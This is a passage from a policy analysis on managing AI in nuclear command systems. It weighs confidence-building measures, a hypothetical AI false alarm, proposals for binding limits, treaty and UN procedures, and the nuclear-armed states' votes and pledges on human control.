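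A state that receives an incident notice learns that an alarming event may have a technical cause. But the sender admits a weakness, and a rival that collected enough notices could estimate how often the system fails. An aggressor could also abuse the procedure by blaming software for a deliberate probe or sending a false notice to delay the other side's response.

Rivals could also rehearse for such incidents. Puscas suggests that armed forces hold regular talks, perhaps yearly, on scenarios in which AI might lead to escalation, and share the results internally. American and Chinese officers might work through a hypothetical failure, such as a warning system that has received corrupted data. Each side would tell the other what it would see on its screens, whom it would call and which moves it would find threatening. Gryazin also recommends national reviews of what could go wrong in nuclear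 command, which could supply further scenarios without either side sharing the reviews themselves.

Officers in the exercise would learn things about the other side that no published doctrine contains. They would also reveal some of their own habits in a crisis, even if the exercise used fictional countries. A delegation acting in bad faith could read from a script and reveal nothing, or use the meeting to learn which false signals frighten its rival most.

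### Promising restraint

In the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Nobel laureates and other experts urged states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems. Wehsener and colleagues list a related norm against "data poisoning", under which states would not corrupt the data that safety-critical systems depend on.

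Two governments could promise not to break into, disrupt or feed false data to each other's NC3. Neither would learn much from this at first, but an officer who later found strange data in a warning system would have slightly less reason to suspect the rival. If investigators traced an intrusion to that rival, it would count as a broken promise and not just ordinary spying.

It is hard to define what the promise covers without revealing secrets, because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. To put them off limits, a government would have to say which ones matter for nuclear command, which would give its rival a list of targets. A government could also abuse the promise by claiming that ordinary military networks were part of its nuclear command, or break it through hackers it does not officially control. Su and colleagues mention that Chinese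 and American experts have discussed the danger of third parties using cyber operations to provoke a conflict.

Spying complicates the promise further. Spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way, so a promise that allowed spying would be difficult to police. Banning spying as well would require intelligence services to give up a valuable source of information that may sometimes reassure a government that no attack is coming.

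Su and colleagues suggest other restraints, including rules for encounters between AI-enabled forces, modelled on the US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). As a near-term goal, they propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms. They believe no such system is in operation yet, although Russia is reportedly developing one, a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. Such a ban would go beyond what most people mean by a CBM. Puscas notes that in multilateral talks, states have generally agreed more readily on openness and cooperation than on measures that constrain them.

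### What diplomats said they would accept

Puscas presented a list of possible CBMs to diplomats from all the UN's regional groups at a workshop in late May 2024. They scored each proposal from 1 to 4, once for how politically acceptable it was and once for the good they expected it to do. The average scores for some of the proposals were:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
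| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold exchanges between scientists outside government | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on high-risk or unacceptable uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The survey was about AI in international security generally, and the nine nuclear-armed states might answer very differently about their own command systems. Participants were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the nine took part. Puscas also warned that a larger group might have voted differently, and differences of a tenth of a point mean very little.

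The diplomats found a measure that each state could carry out alone the most acceptable, but they expected the most benefit from an agreement on which uses of AI are too dangerous. Puscas suggests that this agreement scored lower on acceptability because it would involve a political commitment. Military talks scored well on both acceptability and expected benefit, perhaps because they deal with dangerous situations without committing anyone to a result.

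The scores weigh against Kimball's proposal for reporting to a standing UN expert group, since a similar body came last on both counts. Puscas thinks some states were worried about duplicating other talks and overloading small delegations, though a few participants gave new international mechanisms high scores. Su and colleagues also consider a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic for now. They would begin with bilateral talks and existing meetings, such as the international summits on responsible military AI, and possibly set up a UN body later. In the meantime, they suggest a study through the First Committee or the Conference on Disarmament in which states would say which risks worry them most. This would require much less of states than regular reports on secret systems, and it would suit the gradual approach of Resolution 80/23's sponsors.

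### A false alarm in a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, A and B, are fighting a limited conventional war. A has a machine-learning tool that combines satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. B moves some mobile missile launchers out of their base to protect them from air attack. A's tool was trained on few real nuclear crises, and it wrongly reports, with high confidence, that B is preparing a nuclear strike.

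If the two countries have no CBM, A's commanders look for confirmation, but clouds hide the base from their cameras. They cannot rule out an attack, so they disperse their own launchers and put the crews on alert. B's satellites detect this within the hour. B does not know about the alarm, so it sees the sudden dispersal as a sign that A might be about to use its nuclear forces, and it raises its own alert. A's tool registers the new activity and assigns an even higher probability to its warning. The warning is now partly correct, because the false alarm has led B to make the preparations that the tool reported. Somebody in A may still doubt the warning, as Petrov did in 1983, but B's leaders cannot, because they do not know about it.

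A's leader can use a hotline to ask B's leader whether B is preparing to launch. B's leader would say no whether or not B was planning an attack, so A learns nothing from the denial alone. A's leader also has to decide on the spot whether to admit that software raised the alarm, and B's leader may suspect a threat or a trick. Two frightened leaders talking through interpreters may not get past this point, but if they do, the call can still do some good. B may learn why A's forces are moving and hold its own forces back, and B may explain why the launchers left their base.

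Now suppose the two militaries had also agreed in peacetime on an incident notice. A's duty officers send a short form stating that an automated system has issued a nuclear warning, that A is checking it and has moved certain forces as a precaution, and that another message will follow in fifteen minutes. The form does not identify the sensors or the software. The agreement also requires B to say what its nuclear forces are doing and offer a fact that A can check. B replies that it is sheltering the launchers from air attack and that the support vehicles they would need for a launch are still at the base. A finds the vehicles there using a radar satellite, which can image the base through the clouds.

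Some invented numbers show how much the check can add. Suppose A's officers initially see a 20% chance that B is preparing a strike. B's denial leaves the figure at 20%, because B would deny it either way. If B would pass the check 90% of the time when innocent and 10% of the time when preparing a strike, a pass lowers the chance of a strike to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or just under 3%.

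This can work only if A's officers know that the warning came from an AI tool. Gryazin considers this a minimum requirement for anyone making nuclear decisions, along with the ability to challenge the tool's assumptions and the time to disregard it. The officers must also send the notice before they know that the alarm is false. If they waited until they suspected a malfunction, they would stay silent in the most dangerous cases. The agreement would therefore have to cover every serious alert, but a military that thinks it may be under attack will be reluctant to tell the enemy that it is still deciding what to do.

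Somebody could also forge the messages. Su and colleagues point out that AI-generated fakes spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, so each side would need a reliable way to confirm who had sent a message.

The example favors CBMs because A has at least an hour. If the tool had reported missiles already in flight, a US president would have about seven minutes to decide, by Blair's estimate, and Pakistan's leaders might have less than one minute. Exchanging forms and checking satellites would take too long. For such cases, Gryazin suggests measures that give leaders more time, such as keeping fewer nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch.

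### Do CBMs legitimise AI in nuclear command?

Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states have privately objected to pledges of human control because these might imply that a human decision to use nuclear weapons is acceptable. An early version of the 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The updated text left it out after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it while Washington was seeking supporters.

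The same reasoning applies to CBMs. A procedure for reporting AI failures in nuclear command presupposes that AI will be used there, and a testing standard suggests that any system that passes is fit for use. Governments could also deflect calls for real limits by pointing to CBMs such as hotlines and workshops. Puscas recorded that several states in the talks on autonomous weapons insisted that CBMs must not replace a legally binding agreement. Some states may hesitate to support a voluntary code of conduct because it could weaken their case for a treaty.

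Defenders of CBMs can reply that armed forces are already bringing AI into nuclear command without waiting for approval, and that refusing to discuss false alarms makes them no less likely. Gryazin argues that CBMs can proceed alongside treaty negotiations and establish practices that a treaty could build on. Britain told the talks on autonomous weapons that even a treaty would need CBMs to put it into practice. But Britain also doubted that a treaty could manage the risks adequately, which is the attitude that worries the critics.

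Some of the strongest opponents of nuclear weapons seem to have no objection to calling for human control of them. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 members of the TPNW called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure their weapons were under human control. They evidently did not think this demand would make the weapons more acceptable.

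The objection is weak against hotlines and promises not to tamper with a rival's NC3, which would be useful even if neither side had AI. It is stronger against testing standards, because an official could cite a successful test as a reason to deploy a system. Governments could reduce this risk by adopting standards only alongside a list of excluded uses.

Whether CBMs are a cover for inaction, as critics claim, depends on what governments do afterwards, not on careful wording. The diplomats at Puscas's workshop found sharing good practice in testing easier to accept than agreeing on which uses of AI are unacceptable. The critics will have been right if governments start by sharing good practice and never agree on unacceptable uses.

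## The case for a binding limit, and why many judge it unrealistic

Some people who distrust voluntary measures want a legally binding agreement that forbids nuclear-armed states from putting certain kinds of AI into their command systems, either permanently or until the technology improves. Their proposals come mostly from research institutes and former officials, and several don't specify what legal form the limit should take. Many who sympathise with the aim doubt that the nuclear-armed states would sign. Their reasons include the collapse of US-Russian arms control and the possibility that automation is useful as a threat.

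### What law would add to a pledge

A US president could drop the pledge to keep a human in the loop without warning anyone, by approving a new posture review. Leaving a treaty usually takes longer. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, required a party that wanted to leave to give three months' notice and state its reasons. Three months is not long, but rivals could use it to ask questions or prepare, and the departing government would have to defend its decision at home.

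The same treaty shows how much a legal duty can weaken without anyone withdrawing. According to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and refused to admit US inspectors. The Kremlin still promised to respect the limits on weapons, so part of the treaty worked much like a pledge for its last three years.

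Advocates of a binding limit also object that existing pledges to keep humans in control of the launch decision do not restrict the software that informs it. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, applies this objection to the officials who brief a leader. Even if every state kept AI out of the command itself, these officials would use it to gather information very quickly and could pass on a false warning. The leader might then order a strike by mistake, even with a human in the loop at every step.

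The institute adds an argument about speed that favours a mutual limit. Faster software gives one side's leaders more time to think, but if both sides speed up, neither has an advantage and both may end up leaving more decisions to machines. Each government has a reason to speed up regardless of what the other does, so holding back alone is unattractive.

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment to human control, "ideally a binding agreement". He also wants them to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", which would automatically stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Su and colleagues cite experts who think pledges without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

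But a commitment does not have to be a treaty to cover decision support, and a treaty could still cover only the launch decision. The gap in the existing pledges therefore supports a wider commitment, and only the risk of sudden withdrawal supports a legally binding one. A government that refuses to make a broad promise is unlikely to make the same promise in a treaty.

The last argument is that states can accept a limit more easily before their militaries adopt the technology. Once a military has bought a system, trained its officers on it and retired the old one, giving it up is expensive and may leave a gap in its warning network. Before that, a limit takes away only the option of using it. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wants rivals to agree on rules "before the technology outpaces diplomacy entirely", as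 Deen reported in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*.

### A moratorium on high-risk models

The most detailed proposal comes from Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), which concludes that the P5 should stop integrating high-risk models into the most sensitive parts of NC3. For this study, the European Leadership Network commissioned reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on AI and nuclear weapons, then held two workshops. Experts from all P5 countries attended the second, which included two tabletop exercises.

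To identify these models, Saltini separates the risks of the technology from the risks of the job it does. The technological risks depend on how well people can trace the model's reasoning, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes confident false outputs, weakness against cyberattack, and whether people can steer the model. The risks of the job depend on how much supervision the system has, from light automation of a single task to full autonomy, and on where in NC3 it works:

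| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, finding the best communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Retaliating autonomously |

Saltini left the scoring to later work, and it is difficult because simple formulas can misrank systems. Suppose officials rated the technology from 1 to 4, the job from 1 to 4 and the autonomy from 1 to 3, then added the ratings. A language model that suggested options in a crisis might score 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A simple, fully transparent program that fired missiles whenever certain sensors went silent might score 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The adviser would then count as more dangerous than the automatic launcher. Multiplying these invented ratings widens the gap, to 24 for the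 adviser and 12 for the launcher. A sensible scheme would need a separate rule that excludes some jobs whatever the technology.

A binding limit would also have to deal with software that does several jobs. In Saltini's scheme, analysing sensor data has a moderate impact and spotting launch preparations has a high one, but the same program could do both using the same satellite images.

The moratorium would last until the models became "entirely interpretable" and developers had solved the other technological risks. No large language model has met that condition, and it may be impossible to meet, so a government could reasonably suspect that it was signing a permanent ban. Better performance alone would not bring the moratorium closer to ending, because Saltini treats growing capability as a source of new risks.

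Saltini suggested discussing the moratorium at the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The participants instead issued a statement affirming human control. Sixty countries endorsed it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### From a declaration to a global agreement

The Future of Life Institute's proposal came out of talks that the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran from 2022 to 2024. Experts from the P5 countries met at four roundtables, and the last, in December 2024, included political leaders and military officials.

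Under this plan, the P5 leaders would first jointly declare that humans remain responsible for nuclear decisions, including for the decision-support and communication systems behind them. The UN Security Council could endorse this declaration. The five would also agree on a framework of principles and practical measures, extend it to the other nuclear-armed states, and eventually turn it into "an instrument of global multilateral governance".

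Some of the framework's rules resemble the proposed confidence-building measures, such as the rules that states keep launch command physically separate from warning software and not disrupt each other's nuclear command. Under its new rules, a military that used probabilistic AI to detect threats would need another source of information to check it against, and states would avoid systems that might start a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction. A new intergovernmental agency could recommend standards and run training, perhaps starting with training alone if governments objected to the rest.

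It is unclear whether the plan's final global instrument would be a treaty. The steps before it have much in common with the gradual approach of Resolution 80/23, except that the P5 would begin without the other UN members. The institute lists ten reasons why even these five would struggle to agree, including secrecy, mistrust and the fear of losing an advantage. It adds that none of the five is clear internally about how it might integrate AI into nuclear command, and a government will not readily give up options it has yet to examine. A government might also play down the risks in public while it seeks support for large investments in the technology.

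In a briefer proposal, Rauf told Deen that "enforceable" bilateral or multilateral agreements on the autonomy of advanced AI in nuclear systems could help preserve stability. He did not explain who would enforce them against a state with nuclear weapons, and he thought integrating such AI might be technically inevitable.

None of these proposals would ban military AI in general. CNAS (2022), a Washington defence think tank, judged such a ban probably infeasible because the technology is widely available, but thought states could prohibit or regulate particular uses. It cited the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success, and attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities as failures.

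### Elimination as the only safe limit

In the preamble to their treaty, members of the TPNW describe complete elimination as the only way to guarantee that nobody uses nuclear weapons again, and they say a detonation could happen by accident, miscalculation or design. AI might make an accident or a miscalculation more likely, but removing it would leave all the older causes of both. On this view, a limit on AI is at best a temporary measure, and the members treated it as one in December 2026, when they called for human control of existing arsenals.

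The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) does not mention AI, but its members do not need a separate rule on AI in nuclear command. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and destroy them by an agreed deadline, and a state without nuclear weapons has no nuclear command system to automate. This reasoning gives little guidance, however, for the years or decades before elimination, when the nuclear-armed states will decide what software to buy for their command systems.

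The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a majority of states can adopt a ban without the states it is meant to restrain. The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to convene negotiations, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually discredit nuclear weapons, but so far it binds only states that have none. Non-nuclear states could adopt a treaty on AI in nuclear command in the same way, but it would probably not bind the nuclear-armed states either.

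### Who would have to consent

Choosing a legal form largely means choosing whose consent to seek. The General Assembly could call a conference on a new multilateral treaty by majority vote, as it did for the TPNW. The nuclear-armed states could not prevent the conference, but they could ignore its result. In the Conference on Disarmament, any one of them could stop negotiations from starting.

Amending the NPT would be even harder. A majority of its parties would have to approve the amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's 35-member board at the time. Nearly the same states would then have to ratify it before it took effect. The parties have never amended the treaty, and an amendment would not bind India, Israel or Pakistan, which are not parties to it.

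A protocol, meaning a separate agreement attached to a treaty, could avoid that procedure because it would bind whichever states ratified it. The P5 states have all ratified one before, to the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In it, they promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. They could accept a similar protocol on AI, but each would have to choose to do so. Adopting the text at an NPT review conference would also require consensus, and the 2026 conference could not agree even on a much-reduced final document.

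A bilateral agreement needs the fewest signatures. The United States and China could turn their 2024 statement on human control into a legal commitment without any other state's consent, and Russia could join later. The agreement would leave out the other nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, whose leaders have the least time to judge a warning. But two governments can write and revise rules for their own forces without negotiating with 190 others.

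The Security Council is the only body that could impose a limit on a state without its consent. Its decisions bind all UN members, and in 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540 to require every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members, the P5, so each of them could block a rule about its own command system. Together they could impose a rule on India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, but it would have little legitimacy if it did not also bind them.

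In April 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that only affirmed an existing rule, the duty under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and Japan had proposed the resolution, thirteen members voted for it, and China abstained. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the Council endorse a P5 declaration. Any permanent member could veto that endorsement too, and it would create a legal duty only if the Council worded it as a binding decision.

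The veto also limits how far a treaty could be enforced. A permanent member that broke a treaty on AI could veto any Security Council measure against it, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The other parties could protest, impose their own sanctions, or stop complying. Arms control between great powers has always relied on such reactions, so a treaty on AI would be no weaker in this respect than earlier ones.

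### The end of New START

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year while the two countries negotiated a successor. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). That day, President Trump wrote that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". A Kremlin spokesman quoted by RFE/RL said both sides recognised the need to start talks as soon as possible.

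As of December, the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Washington and Moscow have decades of practice in limiting missiles, which they can count. Sceptics can argue that if the two governments cannot keep even those limits, they seem unlikely to agree on software, which is hard to define and much harder to inspect. The expiry of New START also removed the obvious place for a new commitment. While the treaty was in force, the two governments had a commission that discussed how to carry it out, and they might have attached an understanding on AI to a successor treaty.

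The conclusion is too strong, though, because New START did not fail over AI. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. A rule about software would not require either side to decide how many warheads it needs. The same mistrust would hinder it, but mistrust between these governments has varied greatly over the years.

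### Three large arsenals

Cold War arms control had two main parties, which could settle on roughly equal numbers. China is now becoming a third. Its arsenal could grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). China has refused to negotiate on the grounds that it has only a fraction of the American and Russian totals (*New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms*, The New Arab, 2026).

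Equality is difficult to define with three parties. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China have together, in case it has to deter both at once, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China together. Both can be satisfied only if China has none. The governments might accept less, but any compromise would leave at least one of them with fewer warheads than the other two combined.

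A rule of conduct largely avoids this problem. "No machine may order a launch" applies equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with several thousand, so states don't have to agree on a ratio.

For other uses of AI, the three countries have different interests. China, with its mobile launchers, has the most to fear from AI-assisted surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Saltini writes that China has called on nuclear-weapon states not to use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets. A treaty that covered only command systems would not address that worry, while one that also covered surveillance and targeting would require the United States to give up a possible advantage. A broad agreement would therefore require countries with unequal interests to trade concessions, even if it didn't involve counting warheads.

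### Ratification

A US president who signs a treaty on AI still needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 attend. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, only six more than it needed. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had been the first to sign. Perry World House expects polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere to hinder agreements, either during negotiation or during implementation.

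Senate approval of a treaty would be hard to win, but US law also allows Congress to authorise an arms limitation through ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union. Congress has already passed a statement of policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, which suggests some support for the subject. It could also write a narrow rule into domestic law without waiting for Russia or China. Such a law would not bind other countries, but a later president could not cancel it alone.

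The need for Senate approval also makes rivals doubt American promises. A foreign government may hesitate to make concessions if it expects the Senate to reject the treaty.

### Keeping options open

In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised 2026), Canfil observes that arms control mostly deals with technologies that at least one side already has. This history complicates the argument that states should agree on limits before they deploy a technology. A common explanation for this pattern is that governments fail to foresee the danger. Canfil thinks this is incomplete and offers another based on secrecy.

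In Canfil's formal model, early limits on a new technology appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to expect a short lead. The leading state hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so it cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. While it believes its lead is safe, it sees little reason to accept a limit. By the time it learns otherwise, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Canfil tests this argument with data on agreements since 1850 and case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, two fields in which states did conclude treaties in the 1970s.

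AI in nuclear command fits this account fairly well. The work is secret, outsiders don't know who is ahead, and the United States may think it is ahead. Perry World House lists the wish for flexibility among the obstacles to agreement, citing a later article by Canfil, *The Opacity Trap* (2026). Advocates of an early limit are therefore probably right that governments would give up less by accepting one now, but this is also when governments are least willing to do so.

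Early limits are still possible under Canfil's explanation. It suggests that a leading state could become more interested in them if it knew more about a rival's progress. That is a reason to value the modest exchanges that supporters of confidence-building propose. But a state that learned it was far ahead might become less interested.

Perry World House considers some of these obstacles real but "frequently overstated". Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, however fast laboratories develop it, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be changing for years. Private companies complicate matters, but because of their role, some AI standards and testing practices are already public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement without revealing classified programmes.

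### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a government might want a machine to launch nuclear weapons, although most of the debate assumes that none would. A nuclear threat against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. If a leader handed the launch decision to a computer, the leader could not back down later, and the threat might become more believable.

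They tested this on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, and in the other an AI system would launch the strikes automatically.

Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed British military action from 11% to 20%. In a second study with about 1,060 people and milder wording, the automated threat was again more credible, but it had no statistically significant effect on support for military action. The 117 members of parliament put the chance of a strike at about 39% in both versions, but they were nine points less willing to support military action when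 the threat was automated.

The results make a coercive benefit plausible but not certain. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to convince a sceptical enemy. In the first study, the public thought an accidental strike was about 13 points more likely with automation. That risk might frighten an opponent into backing down, but it also gives leaders a strong reason not to build the system.

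A ban on automated launch could therefore disadvantage some states in a way that the usual pledges do not account for. A state that wants to seize territory under cover of nuclear threats would lose a tool, and others might want automation for defence. Schwartz and Horowitz mention two American writers who argue that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system. But every country that might face an automated threat has a reason to want the ban, including those that might be tempted to make such a threat themselves.

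Perimeter also shows how carefully a treaty would have to define automation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official, who would make the final decision. A treaty that required only human approval would permit this arrangement, even though a machine would determine who could give that approval.

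### Refusing now and never agreeing

Several of these obstacles reflect the politics of 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, *Рябков* (2026), in the business daily Vedomosti, quoted Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as seeing no basis "for now" for official disarmament talks, either with the United States alone or with China included. His refusal leaves room for a later change.

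China's position may also be changing. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat the usual Chinese demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any arms control. The three leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though their joint statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi's omission may mean little, since Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons.

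A sceptic who claims that the nuclear-armed states could never agree would have to show that every possible limit would leave at least one state whose participation is essential worse off than no limit, whoever governed that state. It is hard to believe that a ban on automatic launch would do this. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have already endorsed human control in some form. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have done so in their own statements, and Pakistan did so by signing the Seoul statement, as Su and colleagues note. A ban would not affect their warning systems. The main reason to keep refusing one would be to keep automation as a threat.

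Sceptics have a better case against a limit on decision support. Governments would be giving up software that could provide leaders with better information and more time. They would also have to classify programs that change with every update, and the Future of Life Institute expects verification to be particularly difficult. These problems would remain even if relations between the great powers improved. Agreement may still be possible, because states could limit only a few well-defined tasks, such as choosing targets during a crisis.

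Perry World House thinks governments are unlikely to rebuild the treaty-based approach of the superpower era among three nuclear peers, but it still considers AI in the nuclear domain a promising subject for agreements. It notes that governments have readily disavowed a machine that launches on its own but have not formally renounced one. Its paper introduces a new research project, so this optimism is more a reason to look for agreements than evidence that any will succeed. The agreements Perry World House has in mind need not be legally binding.

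The most likely binding limit would be a short agreement between the United States and China that made their 2024 statement legally binding and required either side to give notice before withdrawing. It would not need equal numbers of warheads or a definition of a high-risk model. But it would not regulate decision-support software, so governments would still need other ways to address how that software shapes a leader's choices.

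## The nuclear-armed states' case for national pledges and talks among themselves

Most nuclear-armed states would rather make their own promises about AI, and discuss the details with a few rivals, than accept terms from a UN majority or a treaty. Only they know how their command systems work, and only they have something to give up in return for a rival's restraint. This preference helps to explain why France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use, voted in 2025 against a UN text that demanded much the same.

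### Who opposed Resolution 80/23, and why

The UN General Assembly's record shows that six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution in the First Committee on 31 October 2025, a month before the Assembly adopted it. They were the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. Argentina and Burundi also voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, as did most governments that rely on American nuclear protection, including Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies. Belarus, where Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons, also abstained.

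The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, one about the technical weaknesses of AI and one that put the subject on the next session's agenda. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and Israel opposed both. North Korea abstained on both and then voted against the text as a whole. China and India abstained every time. Pakistan voted for the paragraph on technical weaknesses, the only vote that any of the nine nuclear-armed states cast in favour of any part of the text.

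The governments gave different reasons. Russia wanted the P5 to discuss the subject among themselves first. Western governments complained that the text ignored the benefits of AI, while Pakistan found it too narrow.

The Western complaint has some substance. Better software might prevent a false alarm like the one in 1983, and a text that lists only dangers can become the starting point for stricter ones. But the resolution does not forbid any use of AI, and a sentence in the preamble about AI's benefits might have met the objection. The companion resolution on military AI in general offers a rough test of how much that omission mattered. As Klare quotes it, that text asks states to address "the opportunities and challenges" of the technology. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed it. France and the United Kingdom did not, which is at least consistent with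 their complaint about Resolution 80/23.

The United States went further in its opposition and also voted against the balanced text. Its delegation warned that the companion resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology and, in a longer quotation given by Bjertén and Varella, over American "warfighters". The warning concerned military AI in general, but a government that holds this view has even more reason to keep the UN away from its nuclear command.

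France and the United Kingdom accept some UN work on nuclear weapons. On the same day, they joined China, India and Pakistan in voting to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. Only the United States and Russia voted against it. The difference is probably that those experts will study how to verify disarmament that nobody has yet agreed to, whereas a debate on AI in nuclear command concerns systems that governments are buying now.

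Pakistan's objection is the opposite of the Western one. After its fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan has good reason to worry about AI in conventional weapons and surveillance as well as in command systems. But a text that covered those other uses would have included the area where the United States probably has the most to lose, so the sponsors could not have satisfied both governments.

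### What the nine have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first broad commitment in their 2022 paper for the NPT review conference, where they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year used similar words about the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In its defence AI strategy, also from 2022, Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

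The US defence act for 2025 also includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise how nuclear weapons function, how crews check that a message comes from the command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". The statement contains no penalty and does not mention the use of AI for warning or advice. Members of Congress introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

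On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, responded within weeks that managing the risks would take more than a human in the loop. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the two presidents addressed only the decision, a much narrower subject than the use of AI across NC3. That narrow scope suits China, among others. Yuan describes Chinese military thinking in which generative AI is a core technology for informing decision-makers, a use the Lima statement does not restrict.

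Russia's commitment is the vaguest of the P5's. Its 2026 report to the NPT conference gives human judgment a "decisive role", which leaves open what else might have a role. India has called human judgment and oversight essential in military uses of AI but has made no specific promise about nuclear weapons. Pakistan went further by endorsing the 2024 Seoul statement on military AI, which calls for human control over the same actions as the Western promise.

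Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, and a pledge about how it commands them would end that ambiguity. North Korea, by contrast, publicly declared in its 2022 law on nuclear forces that a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law probably describes standing orders to officers, since nothing in it mentions a machine. It is still a threat to retaliate without a new decision from the leader, and none of the small groups that now meet would have occasion to ask North Korea what the law means.

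| State | Committee vote on the draft of 80/23 | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use (2022); the decision itself, with China (2024) |
| United Kingdom | Against | The same actions (2022); "human political control" at all times |
| France | Against | The same actions (2022) |
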